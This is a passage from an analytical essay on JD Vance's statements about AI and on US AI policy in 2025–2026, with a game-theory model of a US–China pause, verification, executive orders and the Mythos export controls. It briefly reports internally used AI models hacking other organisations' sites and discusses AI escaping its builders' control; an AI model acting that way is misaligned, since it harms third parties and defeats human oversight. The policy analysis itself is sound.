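The more hopeful reading also has a weakness, because a politician risks nothing by saying "I don't know", and Douthat had made that answer easy by ruling out Skynet. But Vance did accept the premise that an AI might get out of control "in some way" short of Skynet. He could have called it science fiction, as he did with robot armies the following year.

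### Pausing and racing as a game

A simple game with made-up scores illustrates how much depends on Vance's question. The United States and China each choose to pause or to race, without knowing what the other will do. If both pause, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1, because they take the risks of rushing and neither gets ahead. A country that pauses while the other races scores 0. The table gives the American score in each case, and China's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

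| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **The United States races** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

The score for racing alone is the uncertain one. Someone who thinks AI will obey whoever builds it might put this at 4, since the winner gets better weapons and a richer economy than the rest of the world. Someone who thinks a system built in a hurry might escape its builder's control would put it lower, say at 2, because the escaped system would harm the winner first.

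Let *p* be the chance that China pauses. If the United States pauses, it scores 3 if China also pauses and 0 if China races, so its average score is 3*p*. If the United States races, it scores 4 if China pauses and 1 if China also races, so its average is 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Racing therefore scores 1 more on average whatever the value of *p*, so the United States should race even if it is certain that China will pause. China reasons in the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and score 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paused.

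If racing alone scores 2, the average score from racing is 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than one half. With a 60 percent chance that China pauses, for example, pausing scores 1.8 on average and racing 1.6. At 40 percent, pausing scores 1.2 and racing 1.4. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

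The dividing line between the two versions is a score of 3 for racing alone. At that score or above, racing is the better choice if the United States has any doubt that China will pause. Below it, the more dangerous the race is to its winner, the less confident a country needs to be that the other will pause. At a score of 2.5, the United States would need to be two-thirds sure that China will pause, and at 1 it would need to be only one-third sure.

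In the version where the payoff for racing alone is 4, America should race whatever China does. Vance's question about China therefore makes sense only if he thought the answer could change what America should do, which would mean he thought an uncontrolled AI might harm the country that built it. This is the best argument that Vance took the danger seriously in 2025, but it fails if he meant the question rhetorically, as a polite way of saying no.

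### Why verification decides it

China could answer his question by promising to pause, but a promise alone would be weak evidence. Suppose that China secretly means to race. It scores 1 if America races and either 2 or 4 if America pauses, so it wants America to pause and has good reason to promise. A sincere China would make the same promise, so an American president who heard it would learn almost nothing about *p*.

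Inspection changes the scores. Suppose each country has some chance, *d*, of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing again, in which case both score 1. In the harder version, where racing alone scores 4, a country that cheats on an honest partner scores 4 if it gets away with it and 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 4 − 3*d*. Honesty scores 3, so cheating scores worse on average once *d* is greater than one third.

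The honest country also has less to lose, because it sometimes discovers the cheating in time. If each side would catch the other four times in five, pausing is the better choice once the chance that the other side is sincere is above one in eight. Without inspection, pausing would not be the better choice at any level of trust.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built up a huge secret programme after signing it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles.

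AI is easier to inspect than germs in one respect. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which use as much electricity as a city and show up on satellite pictures, and only a few companies make the chips. The use of those chips and progress in algorithms are much harder to check. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in a building without knowing whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A better algorithm, which can fit on a memory stick, can also let a country make progress with the chips it already has.

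Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between the United States and China and an attempt to verify it. In the slowdown ending, the two countries have already been working on the technical means to police an agreement when their diplomats discuss one in December 2027. They agree on nothing then, because neither wants to look as if it is giving in and neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. They make a deal the following July and then begin verifying it. The deal in the race ending is also inspected, but it fails badly. Each country watches the other replace its old AI with the new one, and the inspectors confirm that both have installed the same system, but nobody can confirm that it is safe.

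In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about the future it would like to see. The United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed its authors. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on keeping it under control. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would force more transparency on AI companies and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan in effect replies to the question Vance asked in Rome, though nothing suggests that he has read it.

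The game leaves out that each country has several companies and that a pause can last three weeks or ten years. Its most serious omission is that the two governments may disagree about the scores. If Washington thinks that racing alone scores 2 and Beijing thinks that it scores 4, China will race whatever America does, unless it expects to be caught. An American government that wanted a pause would then have to persuade Chinese leaders that the danger is real, as well as arrange inspections.

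### Would China pause?

Vance treated whether China would keep going if America paused as an open question, and it still is. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, told James Lindsay in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that people are wrong to assume China would keep going if America slowed down, calling the idea "complete BS". In *Nathan Goes to China #3*, from the podcast series The Cognitive Revolution, the host reports that nobody he met in China described AI as a race. The Economist also thought that China was more interested in using AI in production than in a single moment of victory.

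In July 2026, Hajdari's *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. More than 1,100 employees of American AI companies had just asked Washington to help pace the technology, while China had spent the year closing the gap, promoting open-source models and building its own body for the international governance of AI. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) also reported that Chinese developers were catching up, and accused them of often using highly suspicious means.

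None of this shows how China would respond to an American offer to stop, because America has not made one. A country that is behind has little reason to slow down while the leader accelerates, but it might welcome an agreement that stopped both countries before the gap widened. A negotiator could learn more by making a proposal than by studying Beijing's public statements.

American companies have shown that a short pause is possible without China. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked other organisations' sites. They paused training on their new models, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington. Douthat had described a similar case, in which an AI gets out of control in some way. The companies themselves paused, and America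 was not enslaved as a result. The pause lasted a few weeks, much less than most advocates of a pause have in mind, but it shows that there are options between stopping for years and never stopping.

### The race as Vance described it to Glenn Beck

Vance sounded much more certain on the radio show of Glenn Beck, the conservative broadcaster who co-founded Blaze Media. "It's full pedal to the metal, Glenn," he said, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He said America had to keep innovating and could not follow Europe in regulating.

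Blaze Media's report gives only the day of the week for the interview, a Thursday. Vance was already vice president, so it took place after January 2025, but that isn't enough to show that he had moved from doubt to certainty since Rome. He may simply have given a thoughtful answer to Douthat and a rousing one to Beck.

The reasons Vance gave Beck are informative whatever the date. He said the AI he worried about was the kind that helps China develop new weapons and makes its missiles far more accurate. He did not want a future battle in which "we have the muskets, and the Chinese have the M-16s". Every danger in this account comes from China's AI working properly. Nothing in it would lower the score for racing alone, so a listener who accepted it would race regardless of what China did.

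Vance also told Beck that the United States was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He thought this was a small lead, since in AI "six months is a lifetime", and warned that if China caught up, America might never regain its edge. But a country that is twelve months ahead can pause for three and still be ahead, whereas OpenBrain in the scenario was only two months ahead. If Vance's estimate was right, America could then have paused briefly on its own and stayed ahead. A pause has become riskier since, as China has narrowed the gap.

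Others in the administration define the race differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said in September 2025 that it was about getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Krishnan also mentioned national security, but market share is the wrong measure if the race is for military control. If the race is mainly for market share, a pause would cost American companies money, but Vance's talk of enslavement doesn't apply, because a country can win back lost customers in a way that it can't win back its freedom.

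### The openings of 2026

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they paid little attention to AI, the Washington Examiner reported. It got more attention at their September summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. The White House did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

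The dialogue and the incident channel are modest steps, and neither is a pause. The channel could be more useful than it sounds, because a government that has lost control of a model could warn the other before the model's attacks looked like an act of war. But each side would still choose what to disclose, and neither step gives either country a way to check what the other is building, which is necessary to answer Vance's question.

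Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, not Vance, worked on the incident channel in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit. Vance may have pressed for more in private, since he told Douthat in June 2026 that his job was to give the president his opinion and then support whatever the president decided. But he does not seem to have used either summit to publicly ask China for mutual restraint or propose a way to verify it.

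He knows how to argue for such a bargain. Much of the June interview was about the deal with Iran he had helped negotiate. When Douthat asked whether Iran had agreed to destroy its enriched uranium, Vance said it had, but added that "people break contracts". He said that "a big part of this is verifying", and that Iran would get its economic rewards only in stages, as it changed its behaviour. An agreement with China on AI could work similarly, starting with a short pause and some inspections and going further if both sides complied.

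The comparison is limited because inspectors can't weigh an algorithm the way they can weigh enriched uranium. China is also nowhere near as weak as Iran was, and Vance said the Iran deal was good because America had negotiated with an opponent at its weakest. But by that reasoning America should seek terms while it still leads, and the lead was never very long by the estimate he gave Beck.

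## What the administration did about AI, and Vance's part in it

The administration never had to decide on a pause with China, but it made many smaller decisions about AI at home. Most were executive orders, which direct federal agencies and bind companies or states only where an existing law lets an agency bind them. The AI orders of January 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 assign tasks to many officials but none to the vice president. Most of what is known about his part comes from interviews and reporters' unnamed sources.

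### The repeal of Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day, along with many of Biden's other policies. Three days later he signed an order about AI alone, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and required the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered that policy. It also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

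The new order bound only the government. Repealing the old order affected companies by ending their duty to report to the Commerce Department. The new order uses the word "safe" only where it gives the old order's title.

The government kept testing AI models, though. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, mainly to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The government thus did roughly what Mark MacCarthy had asked after the Paris speech, which was to keep such institutes "under whatever name".

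### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Under the Senate's version, a state that kept enforcing such laws could lose its share of a $42 billion broadband programme. Neither version would have created federal rules for AI companies to replace the state laws.

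Vance discussed the ban on the comedian Theo Von's podcast on 7 June. According to the transcript in Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Von called the idea "really sketchy". In favour of the ban, Vance said he did not want "California's progressive regulations to control artificial intelligence", and he brought up the pictures of a black George Washington he had mentioned in Paris. Against it, he agreed with Tennessee's two senators that country musicians in Nashville needed protection from "having their crap stolen by AI". He said he usually had a strong view, but "I can kind of go both ways on this." He doubted that the ban would make it into the final bill.

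Vance's reason for the ban is weaker than his reason against it. Google's own staff designed the image generator that drew those pictures, and no California law required them to, so a ban on state laws would not have stopped Google from doing it again. His concern for the musicians had a stronger basis, because Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to copy a performer's voice without permission, and a broad ban might have stopped the state from enforcing it. Neither reason concerned the dangers Vance had described to Ross Douthat less than three weeks earlier, although several states were then working on laws about chatbots and children.

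Vance may have been vague because he was mediating. According to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026), which the site Sarkariforms reposted, David Sacks and other White House advisers pushed Congress to pass the ban while Vance carried messages between its supporters and the Trump allies fighting it. A mediator has good reason to say he can see both sides, so Vance's remark to Von is poor evidence that he was undecided.

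The ban drew broad opposition. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee statement about the work of its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the critics. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee reached a compromise with the ban's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill.

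Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the vote as a loss for Sacks and for Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and said the ban had been the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Vance, who can vote in the Senate only to break a tie, had no vote on removing the ban, but later that day he cast the tie-breaking vote to pass the bill without it.

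### The AI Action Plan

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, led the writing of the plan Trump had ordered in January. The White House launched it on 23 July 2025 at a live recording of the podcast Sacks co-hosts. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations, including loosening federal and state rules, building more data centres and power supply, and selling American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access.

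Vance told an audience, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." Overregulation was a remote danger, since Congress had passed no general AI law. The administration's plan, which would bind nobody until an agency acted on it, was more moderate than his remark. It recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

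On the same day, Trump signed an order telling agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vance had promised in Paris that the administration would "ensure" AI free of bias, and this order was the closest it came to doing so. The order avoids some of the problems with that promise because it applies only to what the government buys. A company could ignore the rule by not selling to the government, though few large ones would want to.

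### The order against state laws

After losing in Congress, the White House tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order Trump signed in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) says that fifty sets of AI rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups, that some state laws push developers to put "ideological bias" into their models, and that some apply beyond the state's borders. Its example of bias is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says may even force models to give false results.

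A president cannot cancel a state law by decree, so the order works indirectly:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold grants from states that pass such laws or refuse to stop enforcing them.
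- Two independent regulators had to look for ways in which existing federal powers might override state rules.

The order also told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. The child-safety exemption, which seems to address Vance's worries about teenagers and chatbots, applies only to the proposed law, not to the task force's lawsuits or the threats to funding.

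Laws about catastrophic risk have no exemption. The order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the Constitution, and a government lawyer could easily argue that California's law on safety plans is one of them.

The order's argument against Colorado's law is close to the one Vance made to Theo Von about California. But Sacks made the same argument, and the order gives Sacks a part in almost every task. No public evidence shows that Vance shaped the order.

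The draft law went to Congress in March 2026 as a legislative framework. NPR, in a report carried by the Ohio radio station WYSU (2026), found that lawmakers and experts liked the idea of a single set of rules but were disappointed by the lack of detail. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit group, said a federal standard was better than a patchwork but that this one "does not earn the right to replace the good work states are doing". Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, who had objected to the ten-year ban, thought it was a step forward. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a discussion draft of a "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act". The act, which would set rules on transparency and security testing for frontier models, was still a draft in July.

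### The Mythos call

Vance's best-documented intervention on AI is a phone call with the heads of the largest AI companies. According to the Journal, he was alarmed and told them that models like Mythos could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to deal with such attacks. "We all need to work together on this," he said. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the call.

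Reports differ on when it took place and who took part. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, Varghese's Reuters story of 10 April 2026 based on CNBC's reporting, says it took place a week before Anthropic released the model. According to the story, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and two security companies, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike.

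The Journal reported in May that the call took place in April, after a White House briefing that had helped to alarm Vance. Its list of participants includes Elon Musk but not the security companies, and adds Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on the government's side. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* says that Mythos's hacking triggered the call. It also says the call came in the same week as a news report that unauthorised people had got into Mythos through an outside company, so the call almost certainly came after the release.

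None of the three reports mentions a second call, though there may have been two, one with the security companies and a later one with Musk. The Journal describes the April call as a rare moment for senior officials to speak to so many technology executives at once. Vance deserves more credit for foresight if the call came before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, because he would have been acting on a warning that few people had heard rather than reacting to front-page news. Anthropic had been telling the government about the model's abilities before the announcement.

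On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos (Bloomberg, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026). Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei, although the government was in court with his company, Anthropic. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when it would not allow its models to be used for everything the law permits, and Trump had ordered all agencies to stop using them. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that a judge had blocked Trump's order in March. One official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models (*Scoop*).

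Even Sacks took the danger of hacking fairly seriously. He said that whenever Anthropic scared people, one had to ask whether it was a tactic, but that this warning was "more on the real side".

### The oversight order, and what became of it

By early May the White House was considering an order to create a formal oversight process for the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, went on television and compared the process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it, so Hassett was describing something much stricter than Biden's order, which had given nobody the power to block a model.

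The remark upset the administration's allies. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, told the Journal it would overturn Trump's pro-growth policy. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs a group that favours stronger rules, welcomed the administration's change of tone. He also co-leads a political group that Anthropic helps fund.

Vance gave little sign of wanting an approval process. When reporters asked him in May about a mandatory review, he said Trump wanted to be "pro-innovation". Wiles led the policy work, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), and Cairncross led the response to Mythos. The published accounts say little about what Vance did after the call.

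In late May the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI, then canceled it. Trump said the order could have hurt American competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the cancellation followed Sacks's involvement, though Trump was not keen on the order either. Sacks had left his White House post by then but was still advising. According to an unnamed source, he won a shorter review period and kept the review voluntary when others wanted it compulsory.

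Trump signed a new version on 2 June. Accounts differ on how much it had changed. Axios says the cancelled version had stricter requirements, while Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) says earlier drafts gave the government 90 days with a model before release. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

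The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, sets up the review in three steps. Security agencies first develop secret tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

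Judging a model by what it can do makes more sense than judging it by the computing power used to train it, as Biden's order did, because a small model may be very good at hacking. But the government can test an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to show it. A company can avoid the review by not asking whether its model qualifies. The Congressional Research Service similarly points to gaps in coverage if major developers don't take part.

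The 30 days are also counted back from a planned release, so there is no date to count from when a company keeps a model for its own use. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that hacked other organisations' sites were in internal use.

Another part of the order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. These are more or less the institutions Vance had named on the call, so this part reads almost like a reply to him. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share the software flaws they find and agree on which to fix first.

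Funding was a problem because the order relies on money Congress had already approved, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget. A rural hospital with one computer technician might receive a long list of its own weaknesses without enough staff to fix them.

### When the government did block a model

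Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline. They were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released widely that week. In a letter to Amodei on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting both models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), the government feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might get hold of the models and that someone would use them for cyberattacks.

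The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

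The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. Lutnick's department relaxed them on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration had created the licensing regime it had just disclaimed. That is not quite right legally, because the June order says only that its own section on frontier models creates no power to license, and Lutnick was using export controls, which rest on a different law. The result for a company was similar, and in some ways worse, because a developer can't prepare for a letter that arrives on a Friday in the week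 of a launch the way it can for a test with a known pass mark.

Reports of the shutdown name Lutnick, not Vance. In September, Vance complained that companies desperate to defend themselves could not get Anthropic's newest models. He blamed Anthropic and did not mention that his own government was partly responsible. In the spring it had asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more companies, including some that manage critical infrastructure, and in June its ban on foreign users had led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for everyone. The government had reasons to limit access, since each new user is another place from which a model can leak.

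### A strong president and a new name

On 14 September 2026, the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown, Vance told reporters that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should agree on how. That evening Trump appeared to dismiss the need for new rules. He wrote that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" is a strong and smart president with a high IQ, which the country had "in spades". He also wrote that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory powers" over AI companies, and that there was a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres which pleased only China. Edelson (2026) reproduces the posts in *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*.

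Trump was right that he had considerable powers, as Anthropic had found in June. But a president can act only on the dangers he hears about, and under Trump's order companies decide what to show him. Trump will also leave office, and at Samford University in December Vance warned that the next Democratic president would preside over the worst censorship in American history. If the president's judgment is the only guardrail, that president will have the same unchecked power over AI companies as Trump.

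On 29 September, two weeks after his posts, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that SI covers exactly what the law already defines as AI, and that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's social media followers, in which 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes were for "super" over "superior".

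Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Trump wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The new name also makes the debate harder to follow. Some researchers want to ban superintelligence in its older sense, but the government now uses the term for all AI, including email filters, so their proposal can be mistaken for a ban on ordinary AI.

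*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. On 4 December Trump defended the name but said it "might be too super" at times and called for some care.

On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, the companies signed a separate accord, which the trade paper Deadline called a "morally binding" pact to regulate themselves. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the document Trump posted. Breaking the accord may embarrass a company, but no court will enforce it. Vance, presenting the order and the accord, praised cooperation over regulation. A few days later Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), a Russian news report, said he had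 compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it with the official response to Covid-19.

Stricter rules would now have to come from Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute after the November elections, Londono (2026) expected members to try to pass heavy regulation and Trump to be ready to veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

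### Which warnings the government acted on

The government did most about cyberattacks, the danger Vance has warned of most consistently. It is harder to say whether he caused any of it. The Journal says that his April call started the administration's response. Insurance Journal says that Mythos sped up policy work already under way, with Wiles in charge. Bessent was warning the banks at about the same time. Mythos could have prompted both Vance's warning and the June order, without the warning leading to the order. The order's list of hospitals, banks and utilities suggests that somebody took his warning into account, or that he and the drafters had heard the same briefing.

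The administration also responded quickly to political bias in AI, with its July 2025 order on what agencies may buy, but Sacks and Trump had complained about it too, not just Vance.

The government's work on children and chatbots was mostly gathering information. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to young people. The order came four months after Vance's interview in Rome, but earlier lawsuits by several families over their children's deaths are a likelier cause. In October, Vance told the television channel Newsmax that OpenAI's plan to let adults create erotica with ChatGPT was a bad use of AI, according to Gizmodo.

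The government's record on surveillance conflicts with Vance's warning about it. Around the time he gave that warning, in early 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to help with mass surveillance of Americans.

By contrast, the government did a little about loss of control, a danger Vance plays down. The Action Plan proposed relevant research, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 requires AI systems used for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum covers only the systems that national security agencies adopt.

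The table lists Vance's statements beside federal acts from the same period. Items share a row only because they are close in time.

| Date | What Vance said | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | – | Trump revokes Biden's AI order and tells agencies to undo what they did under it |
| February 2025 | Excessive regulation could kill the AI industry (Paris) | The United States declines to sign the summit declaration |
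| May 2025 | Chatbots could be "profoundly dark" for relationships; there may soon be "no cybersecurity" (New York Times) | The House passes a ten-year ban on state AI laws |
| June–July 2025 | "I can kind of go both ways" on the ban (Theo Von's podcast) | The Senate removes the ban, 99 to 1 |
| July 2025 | "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders" (Action Plan launch) | AI Action Plan; order on bias in the models agencies buy |
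| September–October 2025 | Erotica from ChatGPT is a bad use of AI (Newsmax) | Federal Trade Commission questions seven chatbot companies |
| December 2025 | – | Order against state AI laws |
| Early 2026 | Surveillance is a danger of AI (Fox News) | Pentagon names Anthropic a supply chain risk; White House sends Congress a framework to preempt state laws |
| April 2026 | AI could help attackers disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants (call with chief executives) | Bessent and Powell warn the banks; Wiles and Bessent meet Amodei |
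| May 2026 | Trump "wants us to be pro-innovation" (White House briefing) | Trump calls off an order on model oversight |
| June 2026 | – | Order on voluntary model reviews; export controls take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for less than three weeks |
| Mid-September 2026 | "Regulate smartly" (to reporters); "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (All-In podcast) | Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president |
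| Late September 2026 | Hacking is the most obvious bad use of frontier models; cooperation is better than regulation (White House) | Order adopting the name "super intelligence"; companies sign a voluntary accord |
| December 2026 | Congress should protect free speech from AI companies and future governments (Samford University) | Trump says super intelligence "might be too super" at times |

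## Vance's ties to Peter Thiel and other technology investors

David Sacks, who led much of the administration's work on AI, was one of the technology investors who helped Vance into office. Peter Thiel helped him far more. Thiel co-founded PayPal, a payments company, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. He was also the first outside investor in Facebook. He has argued that fear of AI could do as much harm as AI itself, and some critics suspect that Vance got his opposition to AI regulation from Thiel.

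### From Yale to the Senate

Vance first heard Thiel speak in 2011, at Yale Law School. He described the talk in *How I Joined the Resistance*, an essay in The Lamp about becoming Catholic. Thiel told the students that they would spend their lives competing for prestigious jobs that meant little to them. He also said that Silicon Valley put too much effort into software and phones and too little into biology, energy and transport. Thiel thought the two problems were connected, because ambitious people would not compete so hard for a few top jobs if technology were making everyone richer. Vance called the talk "the most significant moment of my time at Yale Law School".

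According to a University of Queensland article (2025), the talk was about Thiel's beliefs that corporations should be freed from constraints and that the state should resemble a startup. Vance mentions neither belief in his own account of the talk.

Vance later emailed Thiel about working in Silicon Valley, according to Dwoskin and Zakrzewski's *Inside the Powerful Peter Thiel Network That Anointed JD Vance*, a July 2024 Washington Post investigation. One of Thiel's associates helped him get a job at a biotechnology company. Vance asked Mithril, one of Thiel's investment firms, to fund the company. Mithril declined but hired Vance in 2016. Fortune (2024) reported that he left in the spring of 2017.

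In 2019 Vance and a former Mithril colleague started their own fund in Ohio, Narya Capital. It had raised $93 million of a planned $125 million, based on a regulatory filing cited in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Hillbilly Elegy’ author starts VC fund backed by Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen* (2020). The backers included Thiel, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and former Google head Eric Schmidt, according to Axios' *J.D. Vance launches VC fund for startups beyond Silicon Valley* (2020). Thiel provided at least 15 percent of the capital, which would be about $14 million of the $93 million. Narya and Thiel both invested in Rumble, a video site popular with conservatives, and in Hallow, a Catholic prayer app. Vance told potential backers at the time that AI was overhyped.

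Thiel's largest contribution was to Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Federal law limited donations to a candidate to $2,900 per person per election, but set no limit on donations to a super PAC, a group that campaigns for a candidate without giving him money. Thiel gave $10 million to the super PAC Protect Ohio Values in 2021 and another $3.5 million in April 2022, after Trump had endorsed Vance, according to BloombergQuint's *Billionaire Thiel Deepens JD Vance Bet With $3.5 Million After Trump Backing*. Fortune puts his total at $15 million and cites Politico's finding that this was the most anyone had given for a single Senate race. The Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report* says the group raised just under $19.8 million and spent nearly $16 million supporting Vance. By Fortune's total, Thiel supplied about three-quarters of the group's money.

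The commission's report dealt with a complaint that the group had illegally helped the campaign by posting its polling and strategy on a little-known blog. The posts included advice on how to win Trump's endorsement. The commission's lawyers recommended dismissing the complaint, mainly because anyone could read the blog.

Thiel also helped Vance make peace with Trump, whom Vance had once called "cultural heroin". According to the NZ Herald, a person close to the campaign confirmed that the three men had met at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, before Vance entered the race, and that Thiel spoke to Trump several times during the campaign. Vance won the primary less than three weeks after Trump endorsed him. He might well have lost without Thiel's money and introduction to Trump.

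### Sacks, Andreessen and Musk

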